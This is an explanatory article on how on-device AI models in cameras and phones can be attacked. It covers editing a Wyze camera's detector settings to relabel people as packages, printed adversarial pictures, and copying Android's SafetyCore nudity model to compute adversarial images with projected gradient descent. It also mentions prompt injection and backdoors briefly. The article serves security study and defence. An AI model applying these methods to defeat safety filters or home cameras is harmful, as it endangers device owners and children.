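# How AI models in connected devices can be taken over, and how owners can keep control

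## How a model on a device differs from firmware as a target

An on-device model is a trained AI model that a camera, phone, robot or home assistant stores and runs itself, instead of sending data to a remote server. Phone apps use such models to fill in missing parts of a picture, answer questions about a text and tell one speaker from another. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, gives three reasons for moving models off the cloud: personal data stays on the device, answers arrive sooner, and the model keeps working without a connection. Moving the model also gives a copy of it to everyone who buys the device or installs the app, including people who want to study or change it.

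Manufacturers have long experience in defending firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and operates its hardware. A model needs other defences as well, because an intruder can take control of it without changing the firmware. Takeover means any state in which an intruder, not the device owner, determines what the model reports or does. The device owner may be a person or an organisation, and does not always want the same protection as the vendor, the company that supplies the device or the model.

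### From the lens to the alert

Raspberry Pi, a maker of small computers, sells a camera module that runs a model inside the image sensor. According to the module's documentation, *AI Camera*, a small image processor first crops the raw picture and scales it to the dimensions the model expects. This produces the input tensor, an array of numbers that represents the picture. Programs on the attached computer normally don't receive this tensor, though a developer can read it out for debugging. It goes straight to an AI accelerator, a chip built to run models quickly and often called an NPU. The accelerator runs the model and produces the output tensor, which for an object detector contains boxes around the things in the picture and a confidence value for each box.

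Software on the computer turns those numbers into a result. It discards every box below a minimum confidence, which it reads from a configuration file, and smooths the rest over time because the raw output is noisy. It then draws the remaining boxes on the screen or passes them to another program. That program sends alerts using a rule such as "if a person appears with more than 60 per cent confidence, notify the phone". On a robot, the rule might stop a wheel instead.

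Other devices do more processing between the camera and the model. In an example from Qualcomm's *Deploy a LiteRT model*, a guide to the chipmaker's development boards, the camera delivers 30 full-HD frames a second. Preprocessing code shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the pixel values, so the model receives about a fortieth as many pixels as the camera recorded. The program then writes the most probable label over the original frame, so someone watching the monitor doesn't see the smaller image that the model classified.

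The model is a file. In LiteRT, a Google format for phones and small devices, the file contains the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs, and the operations to perform with them. It may also contain labels or a vocabulary. An inference engine, the program that reads a model file and carries out its calculations, has to run it. Google's *Get started with LiteRT* lists the steps: load the model into memory, build an interpreter for it, fill in the input tensor, run the calculation, and read the output tensor. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025), a study of the image filter that Google ships with Android, points out that a small number of engines serve most devices and that most of these engines are open source. Each engine supports a fixed set of standard operations, so very different models run on the same code.

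On the Raspberry Pi, the sensor's operating files are in one directory and the models are in another, and the owner can load a different model. Raspberry Pi loosely calls the packaged models "firmware files" too, because the sensor loads them at start-up. But these files contain learned numbers, and the protections that suit firmware only partly suit models.

### How manufacturers protect firmware

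NIST, the US standards institute, describes firmware as software stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, and notes that some devices never receive a firmware update. Its 2018 guidelines, Special Publication 800-193, cover how to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover securely.

Devices check firmware mainly with two cryptographic tools, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short number that a program computes from the whole content of a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the number. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The manufacturer signs the hash of the approved firmware, and the device can then recompute the hash and check the signature.

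Verified boot is a start-up process that runs only software with a valid digital signature. Android's *Verified Boot* describes a chain from a root of trust in the hardware through the bootloader to the system partitions (sections of storage), with each stage checking the next before handing over control. Android's *Use Verified Boot* gives the procedure. The phone loads a small partition whole, computes its hash and won't start if the hash is wrong. A large partition does not fit into memory, so the phone uses a tree of hashes to check it piece by piece as it reads the data. If a check fails while the phone is running, the phone restarts, shows a warning and withholds the damaged data until an update replaces it. Rollback protection adds a tamper-evident record of the newest version, and the phone won't start anything older. Without that record, an intruder could reinstall an old, properly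 signed version with a known security flaw and use the flaw to regain access.

Updates repair flaws that the manufacturer finds later. According to jtsec's *Table requirements and provisions ETSI EN 303 645*, the European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, requires timely security updates and best-practice cryptography for delivering them. It only recommends that the device itself verify an update's authenticity.

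These protections can fail even for firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an attack in which someone with physical access to the device disturbs its supply voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware in lidar (laser distance sensors), describes other gaps. A vehicle's main computer may have verified boot while its sensors have none, so the computer accepts their data without verifying the firmware that produced it. An attacker inside a firmware supplier can insert code before the firmware is signed, so the altered version carries a valid signature. Signing also typically covers only the main firmware image, not the calibration tables and configuration settings that also affect the output. This last gap matters most for models, because their behaviour depends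 heavily on such files.

### Firmware and model compared

| | Firmware | On-device model |
|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Compiled instructions that the processor runs directly | A file of weights and standard operations, which needs an inference engine |
| Does reading it reveal its behaviour? | Largely, given time: an analyst can trace what each branch of the code does | Only in part: every number is visible, but its effect on a new input is not |
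| Can ordinary input redirect it? | Only if the code contains a flaw that the input sets off | Yes: every input shapes the output, and a hostile one needs no programming error |
| How does the vendor patch a flaw? | Correct the code, sign it, send it out | Retrain or replace the model, which narrows the weakness and may cost accuracy |
| Which update channel carries it? | The manufacturer's firmware or system update | A system update, an app update or a separate download |
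| How many devices share a copy? | Units of one product on the same version | Possibly many makers' products: Guyomard and colleagues report one SafetyCore model across all Android devices |

The second and third rows of the table both result from how models learn. During training, an algorithm calculates which way to change each weight to reduce a measure of error called the loss, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. Guyomard and colleagues explain that an attacker who has the finished model can use the same calculation in reverse, keeping the weights fixed and working out how to change each pixel of a picture to increase the loss. A picture has so many pixels that changes too small for a person to notice can together change the model's answer. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. Nothing in the weights shows in advance where these weak spots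 are, and researchers still often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output.

Patching is hard for the same reason. The vendor can train the model to handle one hostile picture correctly, but the attacker can keep generating variants of it. The usual countermeasure, adversarial training, adds many such pictures to the training set. It helps, but according to Guyomard and colleagues it often makes the model worse at its normal task.

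Whether the firmware checks cover a model depends on how the model is delivered. Android's verified boot covers code and data that belong to the installed version of Android, so a model in a system partition is protected like the rest of the system. Verified boot does not cover a model downloaded separately later, which goes unchecked unless the vendor adds its own check. This weakness matters for the Wyze cameras in the next section.

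A hash detects a changed model file as well as it detects changed firmware, so a vendor has good reason to use one. But a matching hash shows only that the model is the one the vendor approved, not how that model will respond to a hostile input. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, states that signed binaries and code integrity checks were never designed for this risk. It adds that a sound, fully verified system can still load a model that someone poisoned before the vendor signed it.

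Hardware isolation has a similar limit. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of the device that the hardware isolates so that the main operating system cannot read or alter it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the whole of the ordinary operating system and wants to steal the model. Its analysis treats the company that distributes the model as trusted and the device as untrusted, so an owner with full control of their own phone would fit the description of the attacker. Enclaves can also protect the owner, in designs covered in a later section, but they pass hostile pictures to the model just as they pass harmless ones. Microsoft describes the same limit for confidential computing, the wider family of such techniques, which guards weights and data against the host system but does not limit what a steered model does through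 the interfaces it may use.

### Three positions for an attacker

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by where they interfere. An input-level attacker controls the data that reaches the model without tampering with the model or the device. A model-level attacker has access to the model file and can copy it, or change its weights or sequence of calculations so that it gives wrong answers even to harmless inputs. An execution-level attacker targets the running process. The device has to decrypt a protected model before using it, and an attacker with root access (full control of the operating system) can then copy the weights from memory.

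The survey also ranks the three by how practical they are. It rates control of the input as a less practical assumption, since a phone's user normally decides what goes into the model. The model file is easier to get at, because an attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. Interfering with the running process is also feasible on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on someone else's.

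This ranking suits a phone app whose user takes the picture, but it suits a doorbell camera poorly because anyone who walks up to the door supplies the input. Similarly, an assistant that summarises incoming messages takes its input from whoever writes to the owner. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a language model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that prompt injection will occur. The ranking fits these devices poorly largely because most of the research available to the survey was on image classifiers in phone apps. Huang and colleagues list malicious prompts and misleading sensor signals as subjects for future work. For cameras, robots and assistants, the input is probably the easiest of the three positions for an attacker to use.

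The ranking also does not cover how an altered model reaches a victim. An attacker who alters the model on their own phone still has to get the altered file onto someone else's device, for instance in a repackaged app that the victim installs or through a compromised update.

### Four routes to takeover

Access is one thing and control another. The cases in the following sections turn the first into the second by four routes.

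*Steering by input.* The intruder presents a picture, sound or text that makes the unmodified model produce the output the intruder wants. Adversarial examples and prompt injection both work this way. Signatures and verified boot cannot help, because nothing they check has changed. Keeping the model file secret does help somewhat. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), summarises an experiment on 244 LiteRT models from real apps, in which researchers converted 92.6 per cent of the models into a form that allows the pixel-by-pixel calculation described above. Attacks with that calculation succeeded 89 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for attacks without a view of the model's insides.

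*Altering the model or its settings.* An intruder may change the model's weights. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, a method that calculates malicious values for selected weights without retraining and leaves the model's performance on harmless inputs intact. The change may also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Other files can be altered too. On the Raspberry Pi camera, anyone able to edit the configuration file could raise the minimum confidence until the detector reported nothing. In another experiment in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, researchers inserted code that distorted pictures during preprocessing and compromised about 82 per cent of 320 Android apps, with no knowledge of the models inside. Firmware-style checks are useful against such changes, provided they cover the altered file.

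*Using the installed model as a tool.* An intruder can leave the model as the vendor shipped it and have it perform its normal function for them, so a hash check would find nothing wrong. There may be little to stop this. DeMistify, an automated program that Tsiatsikas and colleagues also cover, located the models in 1,511 popular apps, bypassed restrictions such as licence checks, and got 1,250 of the apps' models to work for an outside caller. This tested whether the models could be reused and did not target particular owners. Huang and colleagues' five categories of attack (adversarial inputs, backdoors, changed weights, theft and energy drain) do not cover an intruder who puts a victim's model to work.

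An attacker can also target the hardware that runs the model. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker disturbs memory so that a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. If the bit belongs to a weight already in working memory, the model changes while the file in storage still matches its hash. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes monitors inside the chip to defend against such attacks and leaves firmware protection to verified boot. The monitors still depend on verified boot, because an attacker who breaks it can reach their settings and remove the extra protection. A malicious circuit added during the chip's design or manufacture could also bypass the monitors.

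Hardware can also leak information about a model without giving an attacker control of it. Researchers in one of the reviewed papers timed operations on a phone's graphics chip and recovered the structure of models with 97 per cent accuracy, even after the names of the operations had been disguised. Such theft makes it easier to steer the model through its inputs.

### What access is worth, and what researchers have studied

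The success rates above are high, but Huang and colleagues warn that exposure of a local model "does not directly translate into system-level exploitability". An attacker with a perfect copy of the model may have no way to put a picture in front of the victim's camera. Someone who can write to the file still has to find the few weights that matter among a great many, and change them without revealing the tampering by spoiling the model's everyday performance. Copying is not always easy either. In a study described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, but found that the more advanced methods, which read memory or measure side effects of the hardware, often worked in the laboratory and failed on real apps.

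Most of the papers in the review are about defences. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus for papers from 2019 to 2025 and found 260. They kept the 61 that met their criteria (their introduction gives 71), of which 17 were on attacks and 44 on defences.

| Type of attack | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | 6 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 4 | 27 |
| Physical, such as timing the hardware | 2 | 3 |
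| Exposure of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Integrity, meaning tampering with the model or its preprocessing | 2 | 3 |
| Availability, such as draining the battery | 1 | 0 |

The defence counts add up to 43, one short of the total. Adversarial input is the most common subject of the attack papers, and the papers on it and on tampering make up the eight that concern takeover in the sense used here. Both papers on physical attacks are about extracting models. Of the defence papers, 27 are about protecting the vendor's property, and only the three on integrity deal with an intruder who changes what the model does.

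The zero for adversarial input means that the authors found no defence against it built for devices, where memory and battery limit what a defence can do. They searched only for papers that mention on-device inference or a close equivalent, so general work on adversarial training would not turn up. Their search terms did not include prompt injection or AI agents, and they counted only five defence papers that address large language models, all from 2024 and 2025. Evidence on attacks by text therefore has to come from individual cases.

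## Wyze cameras made to report a person as a package

Wyze sells cheap home security cameras that detect people and alert the owner's phone. In August 2024, researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer made one of these cameras report a person as a package without changing the model's weights. *AI'll Be Watching You* (Tracey, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes how they took control of the camera and edited the detector's settings. They also misled the detector by holding printed pictures in front of a person. HiddenLayer's research feeds the security platform it sells (*Advancing the Science of AI Security*), so the company gains from news of such weaknesses, but the researchers play down the printed pictures.

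### An old flaw in a new camera

The researchers needed root access, which gives full control of the camera, and got it through an ordinary programming error in the firmware. The error, called an OS command injection, was in the set-up process. The software built a system command from a user's text without checking it first, so a user could insert other commands and the camera would run them as root.

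Wyze fixed the flaw before HiddenLayer could report it. According to Wyze's *Security-advisory*, a list of fixes by product, the company corrected it in seven camera and doorbell models between 18 and 24 January 2024, including the Cam V3 Pro, the main subject of the study. Wyze released the Cam V4 in March, and Tracey and colleagues found the same flaw in its firmware. The Cam V4 flaw was catalogued as CVE-2024-37066, and Wyze fixed it on 11 July.

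The flaw was serious but awkward to exploit. HiddenLayer's *Crafted WiFI network name (SSID) leads to arbitrary command injection* (2024) rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10. An attacker has to be within Bluetooth range during set-up, but the injected command then stays in the camera's configuration after a restart. On 19 July 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2024).

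NVD's *CVE-2024-37066 Detail* (2024), the US government's record of the flaw, lists only versions before 4.50.4.9222 as vulnerable and names the product as "V4 Pro". HiddenLayer lists every Cam V4 version up to 4.52.4.9887 as vulnerable, and Wyze says 4.52.7.0367 fixed the flaw. An owner running 4.52.4.9887 who checked the government record could therefore have been misled into thinking the camera was safe.

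### A detector delivered outside the firmware

The researchers first examined an older camera, the Cam V3, which they could already access with public tools. They compared the firmware on Wyze's website with the software on the running camera and found a directory of ten files that was not in the published firmware. These files made up the person detector and included the program that ran it, an inference engine, the model and two settings files.

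A separate program on the camera downloaded the files from Wyze's servers, and it restored them when the researchers emptied the directory and ran it. Wyze's download service required only public details, such as the product model and firmware version, so the researchers could also download the V3 Pro's detector files directly. Wyze did not list on-device AI among the V3's features, so an owner would have had little reason to expect a detector on the camera.

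The model was a block of data inside a code library. On the V3, its input was images of 448 by 256 pixels. The V3 Pro used a newer inference engine that ran on an AI accelerator from the chipmaker Ingenic. The V3 Pro's storage also contained six other model files, in a partition missing from the published firmware. Their names suggest faces, vehicles and number plates, but the camera worked as before when the researchers deleted all six. Someone inspecting the storage could easily have examined the wrong models.

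Separate delivery lets a vendor improve the detector without issuing new firmware, but it also leaves the detector outside verified boot.

The detector ran alongside the camera's main program, which placed a picture in memory that both could read and sent the detector a message. The detector replied with a label and box coordinates for each thing it found. These replies contained no confidence scores, so the researchers altered the detector program to log the scores. The camera ran the altered program, so any checks Wyze had built in did not stop someone with root access from changing it.

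### Editing two text files

Both settings files were in plain text and listed the model's five classes (person, vehicle, pet, package and face), with an upper and a lower confidence threshold for each. The researchers suppressed detections by changing the thresholds and made a person appear as a package by changing the labels. The Raspberry Pi camera's configuration file also allows the threshold change in principle, but here researchers made it on a camera that people buy to guard their homes.

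The model still calculated the same numbers for the same picture. Only the way the program used those numbers changed, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

If the edit makes the detector report nothing, the owner stops getting alerts and may eventually wonder why. An edit that relabels people as packages is harder to notice because alerts can keep coming. A burglar would trigger no alert for an owner who had switched on only person alerts, but might trigger a package alert for an owner who had switched on both. An owner who walked past the camera and checked which alert followed would discover either edit, at least if the intruder had left it in place.

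The researchers got in through a firmware flaw, but the files they edited were settings that Wyze delivered separately, so a check on the firmware image would not have covered them. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), a report on the researchers' talk at the DEF CON security conference, is slightly inaccurate in describing the relabelling as manipulation of the firmware.

### Holding up a picture of a car

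Root access also let the researchers test the detector on any picture. They had to do this on the camera itself because no software could emulate its accelerator. They first wrote a program that called the inference engine, but it drew its boxes in the wrong places. They then switched to Wyze's detector program, sent it pictures over the network and read the scores from its log. They found that the detector did not count a face alone as a person, and that the camera alerted the owner to a person only when the score was above 0.5.

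Next they pasted pictures of other objects onto photographs of people and looked for the objects and positions that lowered the person score most. They printed the best candidates and held them up in front of the camera. Then they masked out the printed object in the camera's photograph and ran the detector again.

| Printed picture | Person score | Score for the printed object | Person score with the object masked out |
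|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No detection | Vehicle, 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Dog | 0.45 | Pet, 0.74 | 0.81 |

The last column controls for the possibility that a large board confuses the detector just by hiding part of the body. With the car or the dog masked out, the same part of the body was still hidden, but the person score was back above 0.8, so the content of the picture made the difference. With the dog visible, the detector still gave some weight to the person, but too little for an alert.

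Tracey and colleagues do not think a burglar could rely on this. The effect varied with the distance from the camera and the angle of the board, and small movements could undo it. They report scores for two printed pictures but no success rate over many attempts. A burglar would also have to keep the person score at or below 0.5 in every frame the camera checks, from the pavement to the door, and an owner with vehicle alerts on would still get an alert. The settings edit avoids all these problems because, once made, it works on everyone who walks past, at any distance, and the intruder does not have to be there.

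These were ordinary photographs chosen by trial and error. Computing pictures from a model's weights is a stronger method, as the case of Android's SafetyCore illustrates. HiddenLayer promised a second part of the study on carrying out such computed attacks in the physical world, but it does not seem to have appeared. The only apparent follow-up is HiddenLayer's podcast with Schulz, *Hacking Security Camera AI*.

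### Patterns and lasers since 2024

Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, is working on physical disguises. He trains a model to generate patterns that hide people and vehicles from detectors. The model tests each pattern on detection software and adjusts the pattern if the software still recognises the person or vehicle. In June 2026, he still aimed to test printed fabric with physical cameras, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). By August, the patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*. Fast Company Middle East reports 31.7 million tests, all digital.

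The first public test on a real camera took place that month at DEF CON. Swearingen and a group of video makers covered a Toyota in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for US police forces. Swearingen said the test proved that the pattern worked. TechSpot reported this before the video came out, so his word was the only evidence for the claim.

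In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching another demonstration, of a patterned shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. A detector had drawn a green box marked "PERSON" around the reporter. The box vanished when the shirt was in front of the camera and returned when the shirt was removed, according to A1.ro's *Pare o cămașă obișnuită, dar poate păcăli AI-ul*. Repeating the test with a plain shirt would show how much of the effect came from the pattern. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026) reports that Weckert developed the design against YOLO, an open-source detector. He does not claim that it works on the proprietary systems police use, and the result depends on the detector, distance, angle and light.

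HiddenLayer's printed pictures had much the same weakness, which seems to be general. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that physical attacks are highly sensitive to the camera and the distance. A pattern that works in ordinary light may also fail on a system that adds a thermal camera at night. The survey also reports that a defence that stops a particular kind of pattern often fails on another camera or at another distance.

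A laser pointer may be a more practical threat to home cameras, because the attack does not depend on finding a special picture for each model. Yazhou Tu's team at Auburn University found that laser light reflecting inside the lens confuses the detection systems of smart doorbells from major manufacturers. McAdory (2025) reports in *Assistant professor in CSSE exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras* that at higher intensity the doorbells neither detected nor recorded anything, and did not warn the owner that something was blocking the view. Tu's team was working on software that recognises the stray light, but expected that a lasting fix might require hardware changes.

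### What a signature would have caught

If Wyze had signed the vulnerable cameras' firmware and each camera had checked the signature at every startup, the check would still have passed. Wyze itself released the firmware containing the command injection flaw, so that version would have carried a valid signature. The check would not have covered the detector's files, because they were not in the firmware image. It also could not have detected the printed car, which changes no files.

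Firmware signing is still worth having, but some newer AI cameras have lacked it or implemented it badly. Ubiquiti had to correct its AI Bullet camera because it did not properly validate firmware updates, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Ubiquiti Networks AI Bullet Insufficient Firmware Update Validation* (2025). The flaw let an attacker on the same network run code as root. GCVE (2025) records that Flock's Bravo, a box that runs AI models on camera feeds, shipped with its start-up signature check switched off, so an attacker could install modified firmware.

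The Bravo is one of several Flock devices with known flaws. Gaines, in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, counts 45 flaws across the company's products. Flock Safety replied in November 2025 that exploiting them takes physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware. SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network* disputes this because the official records rate several of the flaws as reachable over a network. It also describes files that activists copied from a working Flock camera and published in September 2026. The camera's Android security patches dated from June 2018. A signature on software that old would confirm only that the software, including its known flaws, came from the vendor.

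Signing the detector's settings as well would have given Wyze camera owners some protection. The camera could have rejected a settings file that someone altered in transit from the server, or that a program without root access changed later. It would also have needed rollback protection to reject older signed files with weaker settings.

The signature alone would have added little protection against an intruder with root access. The program that read the settings was in the same directory as the settings, and the researchers had already altered it. An intruder could have altered it too, to remove the signature check. The researchers had also put a relay between the detector and the main program to read the detector's replies, and an intruder could have used a similar relay to change those replies without altering any files.

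The signature check on the settings would have to run somewhere root access does not reach, such as an enclave. Even then it would protect only the files, and an intruder could still change the settings once the detector had loaded them into ordinary memory. Preventing root access therefore matters more than signing the settings. Wyze had a fix for the root access problem in January but shipped a new camera without it in March.

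Vendor signatures can also stop owners from changing settings on their own devices. Someone whose camera faces a dark path may want a lower threshold for detecting people, but if only Wyze can sign the settings, the camera will reject the owner's edit as well as a burglar's. To accept only the owner's edit, the camera would need proof that the owner approved it.

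## Android's SafetyCore and the same model on every phone

HiddenLayer's researchers found their printed pictures by trial and error. In September 2025, Guyomard and two colleagues at Skyld AI, a French security company, published a more systematic method. They copied the model behind SafetyCore, the Android service that detects nude images, and used its weights to calculate pictures that the model would misclassify. Google Messages blurred the resulting harmless pictures as if they were explicit.

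Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the service runs on Android 9 and later, classifies content only when an app requests it, and sends neither the content nor the results to Google. Google Messages uses it for Sensitive Content Warnings, which blur a picture and show a warning when the model detects nudity. Engadget's *Google Messages starts rolling out sensitive content warnings for nude images* says the user can then block the sender, leave the picture blurred, or view it anyway. Since October 2025 Google has been extending the feature to videos, according to BGR's *Google Messages Just Upgraded Its Safety Feature That Detects Explicit Content* (2025).

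Phone owners had only limited say in this. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* puts the number of installations at over a billion and reports that many users complained SafetyCore had appeared on their phones unannounced. Google replied that users are in control, according to The Hacker News' *Android SafetyCore* (2025). That is fair for the warnings, since they are off by default for adults. They are on by default for teenagers and for children with supervised accounts, whose parents control the setting. But SafetyCore itself has no settings, so nobody can make its model stricter or more lenient.

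### Finding and copying the file

A model file is easy to find because the inference engine must also be able to recognise it. LiteRT files have a fixed four-character identifier near the start. Files in ONNX, another common format, contain layer names that all begin the same way. Guyomard and colleagues searched the files that SafetyCore had downloaded to a Pixel 6 and found a LiteRT model without running the service.

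A vendor can encrypt the model file, which hides these markers, or send the model from a server straight into memory so the phone never stores it. Google had done neither. Both measures would have slowed the researchers down but probably not stopped them, because the app still needs a decrypted copy in memory to run the model, and only an enclave would keep that copy out of reach. Someone with root access to their own phone can attach a monitoring tool to the function that loads the model and save whatever the function receives. That function is not hard to find in an open-source engine.

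The Wyze researchers needed root access to the camera they wanted to mislead. Here the attacker needs root access to their own phone at most, and never touches the victim's.

Like SafetyCore, many other apps leave their models exposed. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of three app stores in which 34 to 76 per cent of on-device models had no protection, depending on the store. More than 80 apps used the same model.

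### From stored integers back to weights

The researchers could classify pictures with the copied model, but to work out how to change a picture, they also needed the gradient. This is a list of numbers for how much the loss (the measure of the model's error) changes when each pixel value changes slightly. LiteRT does not include the code for calculating gradients.

SafetyCore's weights were also quantised, meaning that the file stored them as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimal numbers. Quantisation cuts the space for the weights to about a quarter and speeds up the calculation. The usual method is

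$$w_q = \operatorname{clip}\left(\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}+z\right),\ \alpha_q,\ \beta_q\right)$$

where $w$ is the original weight and $w_q$ the stored integer. The scale $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values, and the zero point $z$ is the integer that stands for zero. The clip function keeps the result between the smallest and largest integers available, $\alpha_q$ and $\beta_q$, which for signed 8-bit numbers are −128 and 127. The approximate inverse is

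$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z)$$

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, the file stores a weight of 0.375 as 19, because 0.375 divided by 0.02 is 18.75. Multiplying 19 by 0.02 gives 0.38, which differs from the original by 0.005. Rounding changes a weight by at most half the scale, here 0.01, though the error is larger for a weight outside the available range. The engine needs the scale and the zero point to run the model, so the file contains both, and anyone who copies it can apply the inverse formula.

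Quantisation interferes with calculating the gradient. A tiny change to the input usually leaves a rounded number unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so there is no useful slope to follow. The researchers therefore used REOM, a research tool that applies the inverse of the quantisation formula and rebuilds the model in PyTorch, a framework that can calculate gradients. They saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the original.

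The researchers still had to work out what the model's output meant. The model took a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and produced four numbers. For explicit pictures, some of these numbers were above 0.5, while for harmless pictures all four were below it. The model's last step also converted each number separately to a value between 0 and 1. From this, they inferred that the model makes four yes-or-no classifications of each picture, and they chose the loss function that developers normally use to train such a model.

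### Calculating a misleading picture

With a gradient and a loss, the researchers could use projected gradient descent, a standard way to make adversarial examples. It changes the picture in many small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $f(x_t)$ is the model's output, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every pixel value, and the method uses only the sign of each entry. Every value moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its value in the original picture, or outside the permitted range of 0 to 1.

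The published listing sets the limit to 0.01 by default, the step to 0.005 and the number of steps to 100. An ordinary picture file has brightness levels from 0 to 255 for each colour, so a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about 2.5 levels, which most people would not notice.

A picture of this size contains 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and the method moves nearly all of them in the direction that increases the loss. For small changes, the loss can rise by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's entries, ignoring their signs. Suppose the entries average 0.001. Changing one value then adds only 0.00001 to the loss, but changing all of them adds about 1.5. For a yes-or-no question, that is enough to lower the model's confidence in the right answer from 90 per cent to 20.

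An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by reducing the loss for that answer. Sound is as vulnerable as pictures, according to Guyomard and colleagues, but text is harder to attack this way because nobody can change a word by one per cent. Attackers often get round this by changing the numbers that represent the words inside the model, then converting the result back into text.

### What happened in Google Messages

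The researchers made three harmless pictures that the copied model classified as explicit, and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and showed its warning. This is better evidence than a test on the copied model alone, because the model on the phone also misclassified the pictures after they passed through the real app.

The reverse attack, which gets an explicit picture past the filter, is more worrying. Guyomard and colleagues state that it works by the same method, but did not illustrate it for ethical reasons. They are probably right, since the calculation differs only in its starting picture and the answer it pushes away from. But a bypass may be harder than a false alarm. If the app blurs a picture whenever any of the four outputs is too high, a bypass has to keep all four low, while a false alarm needs only one to rise. The paper reports no success rate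 in either direction, and its three blurred pictures are far too little evidence for its claim that an attacker can bypass the filter completely, "regardless of the input".

Researchers tried to recover training data from the weights using model inversion, but failed. Model inversion searches for an input that the model scores highly for a category, in the hope that it resembles the training pictures. Because the model is a nudity filter, success could have exposed the people in those pictures. The search quickly collapsed, which the researchers attributed to the variety of the training pictures and the overlap between categories. A better method might still succeed.

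The filter also makes mistakes even when no one is attacking it. Google warns on its help page that it may miss nudity or flag pictures that contain none. The attack lets someone choose which mistake the filter makes and on which picture.

Skyld has a commercial interest in these findings. It offers protection against the copying and reverse engineering of on-device models, according to its entry in b2match's *MWC Open Innovation Challenge 2026*, a trade event directory. Nemitz (2025) reports in *Skyld with 1.5 million euros seed* that the company, founded by co-author Marie Paindavoine, announced €1.5 million of new funding on 1 October 2025, weeks after the paper. The blurred pictures are evidence regardless of who made them, so Skyld's interest matters more for the paper's broad statements about how much damage a copied model can do.

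### Does one copy endanger every phone?

Guyomard and colleagues call the implications severe because all Android devices share the same model. But they tested only one Pixel 6 with one version of SafetyCore, and they acknowledge that adversarial examples may stop working when the vendor releases a new version of the model. The attacker could then copy the new model and calculate new examples with fewer than 30 lines of code.

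The picture also has to arrive nearly intact. The researchers saved theirs in PNG format, which preserves every pixel value, because JPEG compression would have removed part of the added pattern. Google says senders in Google Messages can choose between a version optimised for chat, which uses less data, and one in original quality. An attacker would presumably choose original quality, but Google describes that option as sending at full resolution, and an app can compress a picture without reducing its resolution.

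Image size could be a bigger obstacle. The test pictures were already 224 pixels square, about as big as a thumbnail. A phone has to shrink a normal photograph before the model can classify it, which blends neighbouring pixels and may wipe out the pattern. An attacker could probably account for the shrinking when calculating the pattern, but the study did not test this.

Finally, the attacker has to send the picture to someone who has the warnings switched on. Most adults have to switch them on themselves, so those at risk are mainly children, teenagers and adults who have done so. A successful bypass would show them a nude picture without warning, which is harmful, especially to a child, but it would not give the attacker control over the rest of the phone. A false alarm does less harm because the recipient can still choose to view the picture.

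More apps may depend on the model in future. Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) reports that a test version of Android contains code connecting SafetyCore to the Photo Picker, the standard window for choosing pictures to share. Many apps use the Photo Picker, and some might block minors from sending nude pictures instead of only warning them. A teenager could get past such a block without an adversarial example by sending the picture as a file, which would avoid the Photo Picker.

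Google does not seem to have responded to the study publicly. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026) announced that the company would measure SafetyCore's accuracy on real phones, using encrypted statistics that reveal only totals. Google intends to use the results to adjust thresholds and release updates. Those updates might incidentally stop some adversarial examples from working, but a few altered pictures would barely change totals from a very large number of phones.

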